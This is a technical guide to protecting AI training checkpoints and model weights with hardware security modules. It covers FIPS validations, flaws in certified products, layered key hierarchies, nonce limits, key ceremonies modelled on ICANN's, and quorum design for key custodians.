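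Delays vary by product. In August 2026, 808bits complained that the certified Go module was two major releases behind. Go later received a newer certificate, #5581, and Hurst lists the module it covers among those with ML-DSA.

### Which certificates include post-quantum algorithms

Hurst collected 854 FIPS 140-3 records and found in December 2026 that only 23 of them, or 2.7%, covered ML-KEM or ML-DSA. Seventeen were for software and six for HSMs. NIST lists over 1,000 active modules, so the collection may be incomplete, but a few missing records would hardly change the percentage.

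There are only six HSMs, but all of them must support ML-DSA, the algorithm for signing firmware, because 14 records cover it and only eight of those are for software. At least five also support ML-KEM, which is used for key exchange, because 22 of the 23 records cover it.

The number of validated modules with these algorithms is growing. Six of the eight software certificates with ML-DSA date from November 2026. The nShield 5s has neither algorithm in the firmware that Entrust's policy covers. A buyer who finds no suitable HSM should search again a few months later before settling for one without them.

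Press reports are a poor substitute for the validation records. Quantum Computing Report (2026) calls Crypto4A's module the first quantum-safe HSM with a Level 3 validation under FIPS 140-3. ExecutiveBiz calls Thales's Luna T7 the first HSM to include all the post-quantum algorithms on the NSA's list in such a validation. Both may be true, because the second claim is specifically about including every algorithm on that list. The Luna T7's post-quantum algorithms come with firmware 7.15.1, so the auditor should check that certificate #5450 lists that version.

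### Flaws in validated products

Several certified products have had serious flaws. 808bits describes three that affected keys or signatures, and testing missed each one for a different reason.

**ROCA (2017).** Software from the chip maker Infineon generated the two secret primes of an RSA key with a hidden pattern. When divided by a fixed number M, each prime left the same remainder as some power of 65,537. With M = 210, for example, ordinary primes above 7 can leave 48 remainders, but these primes can leave only 12. The real M was far larger, and the pattern excluded nearly all possible primes.

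The pattern in the primes allowed attackers to calculate 1,024-bit and 2,048-bit private keys from the public keys alone. It also appears in the product of the two primes, which is part of the public key, so anyone can recognize an affected key almost instantly. Estonia had to suspend its national identity cards because of the flaw. Affected chips had been on sale since at least 2012, some with FIPS 140-2 and Common Criteria certificates.

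Infineon's numbers were prime, so a test that checks only for primality would accept them. ROCA showed that a laboratory can confirm that a key has the right form without noticing that the key is predictable.

**The YubiKey FIPS fault (2019).** Yubico's YubiKey is a small device that people plug into a computer to log in. The FIPS version ran self-tests when it powered up, as the standard requires. These tests left predictable data in the memory that held its random numbers. The certified product was therefore weaker than the ordinary YubiKey, which didn't have this fault.

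The fault matters because anyone who learns the random number used to make an ECDSA signature can calculate the private key. For each signature, the device picks a fresh random number k and calculates s = (h + r·d)/k, where h is the hash of the message, d is the private key and r is a public number derived from k. Rearranging the formula gives d = (s·k − h)/r. Both calculations are modulo a fixed number n.

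In the worst case, 80 of the 256 bits of k were predictable. One such signature doesn't reveal the 256-bit key, but four provide 320 bits of information about it, which is enough for known mathematical methods to recover it. The laboratory had presumably confirmed that the self-tests ran and that the random number generator worked, but the error was in how the two shared memory.

In the 2024 EUCLEAK attack, researchers at NinjaLab extracted private keys from Infineon chips by measuring their electromagnetic emissions. The emissions revealed how long the chips took to divide by k, a secret number used in each signature, and that time varied slightly with k's value. The flaw affected the YubiKey 5 FIPS Series and the YubiHSM 2 FIPS, a small HSM. Owners had to replace their YubiKeys because Yubico can't update the firmware.

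FIPS validation unsurprisingly missed EUCLEAK, since laboratories had no approved metric for side-channel leakage. The miss is a more serious failure for Common Criteria, whose highest-level evaluations do include side-channel attacks. NinjaLab counted about 80 of these evaluations over 14 years in which nobody noticed the flaw. A buyer should still ask for a side-channel evaluation, but passing one doesn't prove that a chip doesn't leak.

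Defenders of FIPS 140-3 reply that validation checks a module against a list of requirements and was never meant to find every flaw. 808bits largely agrees but still considers "no validation, no purchase" a sensible minimum, because the program drove many worthless encryption products off the market.

The reply is fair for EUCLEAK but less convincing for ROCA and the YubiKey fault, because the requirements cover the generation of unpredictable keys, which is one of the main reasons to buy an HSM.

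When someone reports a flaw in a validated module, the CMVP passes the technical details to the laboratory that tested it. According to NIST, if the two confirm that the module doesn't conform, the CMVP may eventually take the certificate off the active list. A module can therefore remain active while its manufacturer is already warning customers about it, and a flaw that breaks no requirement may never affect its status. Auditors have to read the manufacturer's security advisories as well as the certificate. They should also ask who made the security chip inside, since the ROCA and EUCLEAK flaws both came from Infineon and reached customers in products sold under other companies' names.

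## Designing the keys of a training cluster

A training cluster has more data to encrypt than an HSM can process and more keys than it can store. Engineers solve both problems by arranging the keys in layers, with each layer encrypted by the one above. The HSM keeps the top key and handles short requests for the rest.

In this example, a cluster of 10,000 hosts (servers) with eight accelerators each trains a model with one trillion parameters. The training job saves a checkpoint every hour, and each host writes its own part, called a shard.

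### Three layers of keys

The **root key** is a 256-bit AES key that stays inside the HSM. It wraps only the keys in the layer below, so the company seldom needs it and can require several people to approve each use.

The middle layer consists of **wrapping keys**, one for each project or site. Headquarters sends each site's wrapping key to the HSM at that site, encrypted so that only that HSM can decrypt it. The site can then work without the root key.

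**Data keys** encrypt the checkpoints themselves. Saving a checkpoint takes three steps:

1. A key service, which is a program that passes requests between the hosts and the HSM, obtains a new random data key for each host, together with a copy wrapped by the project's wrapping key.
2. Each host receives its data key over an encrypted connection and encrypts its shard.
3. The host stores the encrypted shard next to the wrapped data key, then clears the readable key from memory.

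A single data key for the whole checkpoint would be simpler, but it would let anyone who hijacked one host decrypt all of it. With a key for each shard, the intruder can decrypt only one ten-thousandth of the checkpoint. That means the job needs 240,000 data keys a day, far more than an HSM can hold. Microsoft allows 5,000 keys in a Managed HSM, and AWS allows 16,666 in a cluster of its newer CloudHSM modules. Wrapped keys can be kept in ordinary storage instead, where a day's worth, at 40 bytes each, takes up less than 10 MB.

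The key service should request keys that the HSM doesn't store, because permanent keys can be slow to create. According to Microsoft, a Managed HSM creates only one permanent key a second, so 10,000 would take almost three hours. AWS has a separate operation for creating keys that aren't stored, with a limit of at least 10,000 requests a second.

AES is a better choice than RSA for wrapping keys. Microsoft gives unwrapping rates of 2,200 keys a second for 256-bit AES, 1,100 for 2,048-bit RSA and 160 for 4,096-bit RSA. AES also avoids RSA's vulnerability to quantum computers.

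Each key should serve only one purpose. Microsoft advises customers not to let a key that encrypts data also wrap keys for export. Otherwise, an intruder could have the HSM export a secret key wrapped under the data-encrypting key, then have it decrypt the result as ordinary data, revealing the secret key in plaintext.

### Why the checkpoint doesn't pass through the HSM

The weights of this model take up 2 TB at 2 bytes per parameter. A checkpoint is larger because it also holds what the job needs to resume training. It commonly adds a more precise copy of each weight (4 bytes) and two running averages that the training algorithm keeps for that weight (4 bytes each), for a total of 14 bytes per parameter, or 14 TB. The precise copy is as useful to a thief as the 2 TB version, so encrypting only the file labeled "weights" would not protect the model.

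An HSM that encrypted 1 GB a second would take 14,000 seconds, or almost four hours, to encrypt each hourly checkpoint. Published speeds are much lower. Microsoft lists 10,000 AES operations a second for its Azure Cloud HSM, each on 4 KB of data, which is about 41 MB a second. Thales lists 17,000 AES-GCM operations a second for its fastest Luna 7 model, which would be about 70 MB a second if each operation also handled 4 KB.

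| Task | Speed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt 14 TB in an HSM, assumed speed | 1 GB/s | 3 h 53 min |
| Encrypt 14 TB in Azure Cloud HSM, one partition | 41 MB/s | 4 days |
| The same with all three partitions | 123 MB/s | 32 h |
| Encrypt 14 TB in a Luna 7, assuming 4 KB per operation | 70 MB/s | 56 h |
| Unwrap 10,000 data keys in Azure Managed HSM | 2,200 keys/s | 4.5 s |

A partition here is a share of one physical module, and each Azure instance has three partitions. The company would need to dedicate about 95 partitions to encrypting its hourly checkpoints. If the hosts encrypt them instead, each has only 1.4 GB to process, which takes less than a second at 2 GB a second, a modest speed for a server processor with built-in AES instructions. Microsoft also recommends keeping only the upper key in the HSM when customers encrypt large amounts of data.

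### How much data one key can encrypt

AES-GCM is a common method for encrypting the shards. AES works on blocks of 16 bytes, and GCM (Galois/Counter Mode) applies it to longer data. For each piece of data, the software chooses a nonce, a number it must never reuse with the same key. It encrypts the nonce together with a block counter to produce a stream of random-looking bits, and combines this stream with the data bit by bit. It also calculates a tag, a checksum of up to 16 bytes that reveals later changes.

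NIST's specification of GCM, *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (Dworkin, 2007), limits each piece to 32 bytes less than 64 GiB, or about 68.7 GB. The limit exists because GCM's 32-bit counter would start to repeat after 2^32 blocks of 16 bytes. A 14 TB checkpoint therefore needs at least 204 pieces, and the 2 TB of weights need at least 30. The shards in the example are well below the limit, which matters more when somebody merges the weights into a single file for release.

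Smaller pieces are more practical because the software can't check a piece's tag until it has processed the whole piece. With 64 GiB pieces, it would have to hold all that data before it could safely use any of it.

If the pieces are very small, their number can exceed the other limit, which is on how many pieces one key may encrypt. For software that picks nonces at random, this limit is 2^32 (about 4.3 billion). Among q random nonces there are about q²/2 pairs, and each pair of 96-bit nonces matches with probability 2^−96. For q = 2^32, the chance of a repeat is therefore about 2^−33, half the maximum of 2^−32 that Dworkin allows.

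| Size of each piece | Pieces in 14 TB | Whole checkpoints that one key can encrypt |
|---|---|---|
| 64 GiB | 204 | 21 million |
| 64 MiB | 208,617 | 20,587 |
| 4 KiB | 3.4 billion | 1 |

A fresh data key for every shard avoids the problem at any of these sizes. The wrapping key has the same limit if it uses GCM with random nonces, but wrapping 240,000 keys a day would take 49 years to reach it. A cloud provider handles far more requests, so AWS's Key Management Service (AWS KMS) derives a new key for each encryption from the customer's main key and a random 128-bit number. NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2025) asked whether to endorse such a method, because the limit can force busy applications to change keys often.

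If two pieces of data are encrypted with the same key and nonce, they have the same stream S, and combining the two ciphertexts cancels it out: (A ⊕ S) ⊕ (B ⊕ S) = A ⊕ B. An attacker who knows A, perhaps because training started from a published model, can then calculate B. The attacker can probably also work out the secret value used to compute the tags and forge a valid tag for altered data. Dworkin considers unique nonces almost as important as the secrecy of the key.

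Nonces from a counter are safer than random ones as long as the counter never returns to an earlier value. If a host crashes while saving a shard, then restarts and tries again with its counter at zero, it will reuse the old nonces on data that may have changed. The simplest remedy is to request a new data key for every attempt. If several hosts share a key, each needs its own identifier in the nonce. Dworkin suggests 32 bits for the device and 64 for its counter.

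Dworkin also requires validated products to generate nonces inside a cryptographic module. The hosts do the bulk encryption, so a company that needs FIPS validation for stored checkpoints must use a validated software library on the hosts as well as a validated HSM.

### Restarting 10,000 hosts at once

After a power failure or a software update, every host requests a data key within a few seconds. The delay in getting one depends on the service and the type of key.

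AWS's *Request quotas* lists a limit of 10,000 symmetric requests a second in most regions and up to 100,000 in the three largest. If the keys are in the customer's own CloudHSM cluster, the limit falls to 1,800, and AWS doesn't raise it on request. A key manager in front of the HSM can be slower still. In Thales' *AWS XKS Performance Summary*, one key manager with one HSM handled 843 requests a second from 20 simulated clients.

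| System | Requests per second | Time for 10,000 keys |
|---|---|---|
| AWS KMS, lowest standard limit | 10,000 | 1 s |
| Azure Managed HSM, 256-bit AES, one partition | 2,200 | 4.5 s |
| AWS KMS with the customer's CloudHSM cluster | 1,800 | 5.6 s |
| Azure Managed HSM, 2,048-bit RSA, one partition | 1,100 | 9 s |
| Thales key manager with one HSM | 843 | 12 s |
| Azure Managed HSM, 4,096-bit RSA, one partition | 160 | 63 s |

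Microsoft measured its rates with a single key and warns that requests spread over many keys are slower. Layering the keys helps because one wrapping key decrypts all 10,000 data keys.

Connections are a tighter limit than speed. AWS allows 900 client connections to a CloudHSM cluster, however many modules it contains. Connecting 10,000 hosts directly would take 12 clusters, but AWS allows only four by default. If the hosts instead connect through 20 key servers that keep their connections open, each server handles 500 hosts and the CloudHSM cluster has only 20 clients.

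Permanent connections also avoid a rush of logins. HashiCorp's *Increased Authentication Latency with AWS CloudHSM hsm2m.medium Instance Type* describes long delays on AWS's newer modules when many clients logged in at once. AWS corrected the firmware in December 2025, but customers with clusters created before December 20 must reset their user passwords to get the fix.

The key servers are a tempting target if readable data keys pass through them. To avoid this, the HSM can check that a host meets the conditions for receiving a data key, unwrap the key internally, and encrypt it again with the host's public key. The key server then forwards a message it can't decrypt. At Microsoft's speeds for AES unwrapping and 2,048-bit RSA wrapping (2,200 a second each), one partition could serve 1,100 hosts a second, or all 10,000 in about nine seconds. The actual rate would be lower because every host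 has a different public key, so the operator should measure it.

Hosts that time out and retry immediately can multiply the load. Delaying each host's first request by a random time of up to 30 seconds lowers the average to 333 requests a second.

One module can therefore carry the load in this example, and the others provide reliability. AWS recommends enough modules for the peak load plus one, and at least three in separate zones if newly created keys must survive a failure. Microsoft occasionally takes partitions out of service for repairs and updates, and advises customers who need a guaranteed rate to plan on the capacity of only one of the three partitions. Three modules in different racks would suit this cluster, since the third can carry the load if one fails during maintenance on another.

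### Rotating keys

Rotation means replacing a key with a new one. To rotate a key in the upper layers, the HSM can rewrap the keys below it, decrypting each with the old key and encrypting it with the new one. The checkpoints don't change. If the company has 50 wrapping keys, replacing the root key takes less than a second of computing, though gathering the people to approve it takes longer.

Suppose the company has kept 500 checkpoints, with 5 million data keys in total. At Microsoft's AES speeds, one partition can rewrap the keys in about 78 minutes. Re-encrypting the checkpoints themselves would mean reading, decrypting, encrypting and writing 7 petabytes. Reading alone would take 19 hours at 100 GB a second.

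Rewrapping doesn't help if a thief already has a data key, because that key still opens the same file. It also doesn't help if the thief has both the old wrapping key and copies of the data keys wrapped with it. In both cases the company has to re-encrypt the checkpoints with new data keys. Rewrapping is enough for scheduled changes, or when a departing administrator could use the HSM but couldn't export keys or collect data keys.

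In cloud services, "rotation" often means only that the service uses a new version of the key for new operations. Old versions remain so that customers can still decrypt existing data. An operator who wants to retire an old version must first rewrap everything wrapped under it. AWS also limits each key to 25 on-demand rotations, which a monthly schedule would use up in just over two years, and recommends automatic rotation instead. Microsoft allows 100 versions of a key in Managed HSM.

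### Deleting a checkpoint by destroying its key

A company may have copies of an old checkpoint on several storage systems and backup tapes. It can make every copy unreadable by destroying the data keys, without finding and overwriting 14 TB on each system or tape set. The NSA guidance recommends irretrievably deleting models and cryptographic keys at the end of any process that exposed them.

The wrapped data keys are also on the backups, so deleting them from the main storage achieves little while an old tape has a copy and the HSM still holds the wrapping key. The company then has to destroy the wrapping key too, which makes everything else under it unreadable.

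The company therefore benefits from deciding in advance what it will want to delete together. If each training run has its own wrapping key, the company can erase a canceled run without touching the others. To do this, staff must destroy that run's wrapping key in every HSM and HSM backup, and wait for hosts to clear any data keys still in memory. This does not erase copies of the weights that somebody saved unencrypted.

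Deletion by key can also help an attacker, because an intruder who destroys the root key and its backups makes every checkpoint useless in seconds. Cloud providers build in a delay before they destroy a key permanently. Microsoft separates deleting a key from purging it, and AWS schedules deletions so that customers can cancel them. An operator with its own HSMs should require several people to authorize the destruction of a root key.

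### Keeping a backup at another site

The data keys and wrapping keys are already encrypted, so the company can copy them to a second site like any other file. They still need protection against deletion, since losing a few megabytes of wrapped keys is as bad as losing the checkpoints they protect. The NSA guidance recommends storing backups where nobody can alter them.

The root key needs a backup in a second HSM that is at least as well protected as the first. Creating data keys doesn't change the root key, so its backup stays up to date until the next rotation. If the HSM instead stored every key and was backed up nightly, a failure in the evening would destroy all the keys created since the previous night's backup.

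Three modules in one building still need a backup module at another site, because a single event can erase all three. Suppose each has a 1% chance per year of erasing itself by accident, and a replacement takes a week. If the erasures were independent, the chance of all three being empty at once would be about one in a billion per year. It is more likely that a cooling failure, a faulty firmware update, or an administrator's erase command that the cluster copies to every member would empty them together. The remote module should therefore have a separate cooling system and receive updates later than the others, and commands to the main cluster should not reach it automatically. Staff should also practice restoring from it, because an untested backup may turn out to be missing a smart card or a password.

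### When every HSM is unreachable or erased

A training job in progress keeps running if the HSMs stop, because the weights are in the accelerators' memory and the computation doesn't use the HSMs. The first problem comes at the next checkpoint, when the hosts need new data keys and wrapped copies of them.

The key service can give each host a day's supply of keys in advance, or 24 for hourly checkpoints. An intruder on the host could steal these keys, but could also read the weights there directly. Alternatively, the hosts can hold a public key whose private half is in the HSM. Each host then creates its own data keys and wraps them with the public key, so it needs the HSM to load a checkpoint but not to save one. If the company keeps checkpoints for many years, this public key should use a post-quantum algorithm.

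Neither method helps a host that restarts, since it has lost the keys in its memory and can't load its shard. If each host fails once in five years on average, a cluster of 10,000 has a failure every 4.4 hours. Large training jobs usually stop when one host drops out, unless a spare can copy the missing data from another host. The operator therefore has a few hours to restore at least one HSM before 80,000 accelerators sit idle. At an assumed $2 an hour for each accelerator, that costs $160,000 an hour, much more than a spare HSM.

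If all the HSMs have erased their keys and there is a working backup, the delay depends mainly on how quickly the authorized people can reach it. Without a backup, staff should above all avoid restarting the hosts, because the job still has the current weights in memory. Staff can then create a new root key, issue new data keys and save a fresh checkpoint. They can also rewrap any old data keys that hosts still hold, but checkpoints encrypted with other old keys are lost for good. If the event that erased the HSMs also cut power to the accelerators, the whole training run is lost.

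### Signing keys for firmware, code and checkpoints

Signing keys belong outside this hierarchy, because they protect the integrity of software and weights rather than their secrecy.

The company needs separate keys for firmware, code and checkpoints because each has a different pattern of use.

| | Firmware | Code | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures in this example | A few a year | Many a day | 24 a day |
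| Source of the request | Release manager | Build server | Training job |
| What a forger can do | Control accelerators beneath the operating system | Run programs on the hosts | Replace the model with an altered one |
| If the company loses the key | It may be unable to update some devices | It installs a new public key on the hosts | It starts using a new key |
| Need for a backup | Essential | Useful | Low |

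A firmware key is the hardest to replace. It is also the least used, so several people can approve each signature in person. In-person approval is impractical for code and checkpoints because software requests those signatures automatically, but an operator can at least count them. If the checkpoint key normally signs once an hour, a second signature within the hour should trigger an alert.

Rotation works differently for signing keys. Rewrapping a stolen signing key is pointless. Every machine has to reject the old public key, which also invalidates the signatures on legitimate files, so the operator has to sign those files again with a new private key.

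Checkpoints still need signatures when they are encrypted with AES-GCM. Anyone with a data key, including every host that is only supposed to read the shard, can alter the shard and calculate a new valid tag. The risk is greater if hosts wrap their own data keys with a public key, because anyone who has that public key can produce an encrypted checkpoint that the HSM will open. The NSA guidance recommends digital signatures and checksums to confirm where a model came from and that nobody has changed it.

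One signature can cover all 10,000 shards. Each host hashes its encrypted shard, the job collects the hashes in a list of about 320 kB, and the HSM signs the hash of that list. When a host loads a shard, it checks the signature on the list and compares the shard's hash with the one in the list.

HSMs can easily handle one signature an hour. AWS reports that a cluster of two HSMs produces 2,000 RSA signatures a second. AWS KMS also supports ML-DSA, a post-quantum signature algorithm, with a limit of 1,000 requests a second.

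A valid signature doesn't show that a checkpoint is the latest one. An intruder could replace today's files with a complete, correctly signed set from last month, undoing weeks of training or bringing back a fault that the developers had fixed. The signed list should therefore include the name of the run and a number that rises with each checkpoint, and hosts should refuse any checkpoint with a lower number than the last one they loaded. Developers sometimes need to return to an older checkpoint, and the NSA guidance advises preparing for this. In that case, a person should sign a separate instruction that names the older checkpoint, using a key that the training job can't access.

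## Sharing control of the root key among several people

A company can require several people to approve each use of its root key by setting a quorum rule, under which any m of n named custodians must take part before the HSM performs the operation. It does this at a key ceremony, a scripted procedure in which staff create the root key in front of witnesses and hand out the smart cards that control it.

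The best-documented key ceremonies are ICANN's, for the key used to authenticate the other keys in the internet's domain name system. The root zone, the top level of that system, has been signed since 2010, according to CircleID's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*. IANA, the arm of ICANN that manages this key, publishes the ceremonies' rules, scripts and video recordings. An AI developer is unlikely to publish such material, but it can copy most of the procedure.

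### Who holds what at ICANN

ICANN keeps the root key at two sites. Each site has one safe for the HSMs and another with locked boxes for the smart cards of seven "crypto officers". Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022), nobody can reach a card alone. Two staff members must enter the safe room together, a third person opens the card safe, and the box opens only with both the officer's key and the ceremony administrator's key. A different person knows the combination of the HSM safe.

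IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of the seven officers to activate an HSM and to stay while it is active. The officers come from separate organizations with no ties to ICANN or to Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone. Seven other outsiders each hold a share of the recovery key that decrypts the backups, and five of them are needed to rebuild that key.

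Every card has the same PIN, 11223344, which IANA publishes. Nobody can lose access by forgetting it, but it adds no security. The cards are in the same building as the HSMs, so a burglar who emptied both safes could activate the key. ICANN's staff could also open the boxes holding the cards without the officers. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) tells them to drill the boxes open, on film, if the officers can't attend in time.

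ICANN's quorum therefore makes misuse easy to notice but not impossible. That is enough for a signing key, because ICANN can replace the key once it knows of a theft. An AI developer can't take back stolen weights, so its custodians should keep their cards away from the HSM and choose secret PINs. The company also needs enough custodians to still reach a quorum when some lose a card or forget a PIN.

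### A ceremony from start to finish

IANA wrote the 2022 procedure for its older modules and issued IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2024) as it prepared to change them. The order of the steps suits any make of HSM. For an AI company's root key, it would look like this:

1. When the module arrives, two people compare its serial number and the number on its tamper-evident bag with figures that the manufacturer sent separately. They reseal it in a new numbered bag, log the number and lock the module in a safe.
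2. On the day of the ceremony, they check the seal again, connect the HSM to a clean laptop and compare its firmware version with the validation certificate.
3. They configure the HSM to require the custodians' cards. The HSM generates a recovery key for encrypting backups and writes shares of it to smart cards.
4. The custodians insert their cards, and the HSM generates the root key. The administrator reads out a fingerprint of the key, which the witnesses write down.
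5. Staff back up the encrypted root key, restore it to the other HSMs on site and run a test operation on each.
6. Couriers take backups to the other sites.
7. Staff deactivate the HSMs and seal them in numbered bags. The witnesses sign the script, and a copy goes to another building.

A seal helps only if somebody compares its number with a record that an intruder couldn't change. In PCH's *DNSSEC Key Ceremony Script* (2018), which another operator used for its own domain name keys, the administrator reads out each seal and serial number, and a witness checks it against the script of the previous ceremony. IANA also films the first inspection of a new module, and the files for its *Root KSK Ceremony 60* include this footage and a separate script for the inspection.

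Malicious software on the laptop could send the HSM something different from what it shows the custodians. CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) describes a laptop that starts from a DVD, which nobody can alter between ceremonies. IANA publishes the operating system with its hash, so outsiders can check what the laptop ran.

ICANN's fingerprint is a hash of the public half of the key. An AES root key has no public half, so staff would instead record a key check value, which is a few bytes of the output from encrypting a fixed block with the key. If a restored backup gives the same value, it almost certainly contains the same key.

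IANA makes two backups for each site and advises couriers not to travel together. If anyone loses track of a backup on the way, IANA treats the new key as compromised and never puts it into service. Discarding the key is easy at that stage because no data depends on it yet.

ICANN keeps an unusually complete record of its ceremonies. For IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 58*, the record includes the annotated script, footage from three audit cameras and the signing logs. Witnesses initial each step and note the time. Generating a key requires at least nine people. Setting up the first HSM with a new recovery key requires 20, because all seven officers and seven share holders must attend.

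Creating a key takes much less time than getting other systems to trust it. ICANN generated its current root signing key on April 26, 2024, and began using it on October 11, 2026. According to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, the switch went as planned, though ICANN was looking into reports of some affected systems. A firmware signing key needs a similar wait if thousands of accelerators must first receive the new public key, but an AES root key does not, because only the company's own HSMs use it.

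### Splitting a key with Shamir's method

With the bit-by-bit splitting described earlier, the key cannot be recovered if one custodian loses a part. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method that splits a key into n shares, any m of which are enough to reconstruct it.

The method encodes the key as the height at which a curve crosses the vertical axis. Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and so on. For a 3-of-5 quorum, the HSM picks a random parabola that crosses the axis at the key and gives each custodian a different point on it.

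Suppose the key is 7 and all calculations are modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 17. The HSM picks two random numbers, here 5 and 1, to get the curve f(x) = 7 + 5x + x². The shares are its values at 1 to 5:

| Custodian | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 13 | 4 | 14 | 9 | 6 |

Custodians 1, 2 and 3 can recover the key, 7, by computing 3 × 13 − 3 × 4 + 14 = 41 and taking the remainder after dividing by 17. Any other three custodians can do the same with different multipliers.

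If only custodians 1 and 2 conspire, they can reduce the calculation to 27 plus the third share. That share could be anything from 0 to 16, and each value gives a different key, so all 17 keys remain equally likely. Real systems use much larger numbers, but the two conspirators still learn nothing about the key, however much computing power they have.

### Counting approvals instead

Splitting the key works well for backups but is weaker for daily use, because the whole key exists wherever the shares are combined. ICANN therefore uses shares only for recovery. For signing, the whole key stays inside the HSM, which checks that three officers' cards are present.

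This arrangement relies on the HSM to count the custodians' approvals correctly. An attacker who exploits a flaw in its firmware, or succeeds in a physical attack, gets the key without any custodian's help. *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, a plan for managing the root signing key, would have given shares of the key to several organizations instead.

With threshold signatures, each member computes part of a signature, and the whole key never exists in one place. *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (2026) notes that ordinary HSM firmware doesn't support this. In its design, members approve requests with ordinary signatures, so they can keep their approval keys in their existing HSMs. For a root key that unwraps other keys, the practical choice is to count approvals inside the HSM and split the backup into shares.

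### Choosing m and n

A higher m makes a conspiracy harder but also makes it more likely that too few custodians will be available. For example, each custodian might have a 5% chance of being under an attacker's control and, separately, a 10% chance of being unavailable on a given day.

If each custodian in a 3-of-5 quorum independently has a 5% chance of being compromised, the chance that exactly three are compromised is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², or 0.113%, where 10 is the number of ways to choose three custodians from five. The chance that three or more are compromised is about 0.12%. The key is unusable if three or more custodians are unavailable. If each independently has a 10% chance of being unavailable, the chance of this is about 0.86%.

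| Quorum | Attacker controls a quorum | Too few custodians available |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 0.25% | 19% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.73% | 2.8% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| 3 of 7 | 0.38% | 0.02% |
| 4 of 7 | 0.02% | 0.27% |
| 5 of 7 | 0.0006% | 2.6% |

A 4-of-7 quorum is harder to abuse than 3 of 5, because four custodians must collude instead of three, and it still works when three are unavailable instead of two. It does require vetting and training two more custodians. ICANN's two quorums suit how often each is used. It needs three of seven officers every quarter, so availability matters more there. Recovery is rare, so it can require five of seven shares.

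The 5% is a guess, and nobody has good figures for how often people in such positions take bribes. The table is more useful for comparing quorums than for predicting a theft.

### When custodians fail together

The chance of a hostile quorum is 0.12% only if custodians fail independently, which is rarely true of five colleagues. If there is also a 1% chance that one person, such as a senior manager or an official with a court order, can make all five cooperate, the chance of a hostile quorum rises to 1.1%. Adding more custodians under the same manager can't bring it below 1%.

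Availability falls in the same way. If all five people work in an office that has a 2% chance of being closed on a given day, the chance that too few are available rises from 0.86% to 2.8%.

Any group of custodians who could fail together, such as those in one office, should have at most m − 1 members, so that it cannot act alone, and at most n − m, so that the others can act without it. In a 3-of-5 scheme, both limits are two, so the custodians must come from at least three offices. In a 4-of-7 scheme, both limits are three, and three offices are again enough.

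Some custodians have to be outsiders, as at ICANN, to protect the key against pressure from the company's own leadership, because separate offices don't help with that. The outsiders might come from an audit firm or a law firm. An AI developer may be reluctant to depend on them, but they can't use the key by themselves if they hold fewer than m cards. If insiders also hold fewer than m, neither group can use the key without the other.

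The Covid-19 pandemic tested how well shared control works when many people are unavailable at once. In a revision dated April 7, 2020, IANA added a plan for long periods in which people or sites are unavailable. Under the plan, officers sign further ahead than usual. Officers who can't travel can also send their box keys by courier in sealed packaging.

ICANN can plan ceremonies weeks in advance, but the operator of a training cluster can't wait that long if all its HSMs have erased their keys. Idle accelerators cost $160,000 an hour, as calculated earlier, so waiting two days for a custodian to fly in would cost $7.7 million. At least m custodians should therefore live within a few hours of a backup module, though not all in one place.

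### Security officer, operator and auditor

A quorum is of little use if one of its members also runs the HSM and reviews the logs. Companies usually separate three roles:

| Role | May | May not |
|---|---|---|
| Security officer | Propose rules for keys and access | Use the keys or run the HSMs |
| Operator | Restart modules, replace hardware, watch the load | Change the rules or delete logs |
| Auditor | Read logs, scripts and recordings | Change anything |

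ICANN divides the work even more finely, barring anyone who knows the combination of the HSM safe from ever holding the combination of the card safe. An audit policy listed in IANA's *Policies and Procedures* requires IANA to be able to trace each operation to a time and a responsible person.

An HSM can enforce part of this separation. *A Formally Verified Configuration for Hardware Security Modules in the Cloud* (2021) describes a setup in which key managers create the keys, but only the security officer can mark one as trusted to wrap other sensitive keys. A key manager can let such a key wrap and unwrap other keys but can't let it decrypt data, which blocks the attack described earlier, where someone exports a key and then decrypts it as ordinary data. The paper proves that the trusted keys stay secret under these rules. The proof applies to a mathematical model, so it doesn't rule out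 a bug in a particular HSM's firmware.

### Which acts need a quorum

ICANN's officers hold a ceremony about four times a year, where they use the root signing key to approve the keys that Verisign will use for the next three months. With layered keys, an AI company's custodians likewise only have to approve each site's wrapping key, not the daily requests.

| Act | Approval |
|---|---|
| Export, restore or destroy the root key | Quorum |
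| Change the custodians or the value of m | Quorum |
| Change which machines may obtain keys | Quorum |
| Update the HSM's firmware | Quorum |
| Sign accelerator firmware | Quorum |
| Unwrap a data key for an approved host | None |
| Sign the hourly checkpoint | None, with an alert for extra signatures |
| Restart a site's HSM after a power cut | None at a guarded site |
| Block a host or suspend a key | One person |

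Policy changes and firmware updates belong in the first group because either can expose the keys as an export would. An intruder who adds a machine to the approved list can request the keys from it, and altered firmware could skip the count of approvals. Routine key requests shouldn't need human approval, because nobody can approve 10,000 of them after a restart, and people who approve requests all day soon stop reading them. Emergency stops should need only one person, since waiting for a second could give an intruder time to steal the weights, while a mistaken stop only wastes some computing time.

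Custodians also need an independent way to check what they are approving. At ICANN, a Verisign representative can confirm the request by reading its hash aloud, in person or over a loudspeaker. Custodians who approve accelerator firmware could each calculate its hash on a different machine and compare it with the hash shown at the ceremony.

### What the SL5 draft requires

The draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires two authorized people to approve privileged operations. Each organization lists its own privileged operations, but the draft emphasizes those involving the most sensitive models and the keys that protect them. Organizations must enforce the rule technically, by splitting keys or using software that waits for several approvals, because a written policy isn't enough.

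The draft rates staff on a separate scale of sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on what they can access. At least one of the two people who approve an operation on weights must be a SenL-5 custodian. The two-person rule for entering the rooms applies separately, so two people in the room don't count as two approvals.

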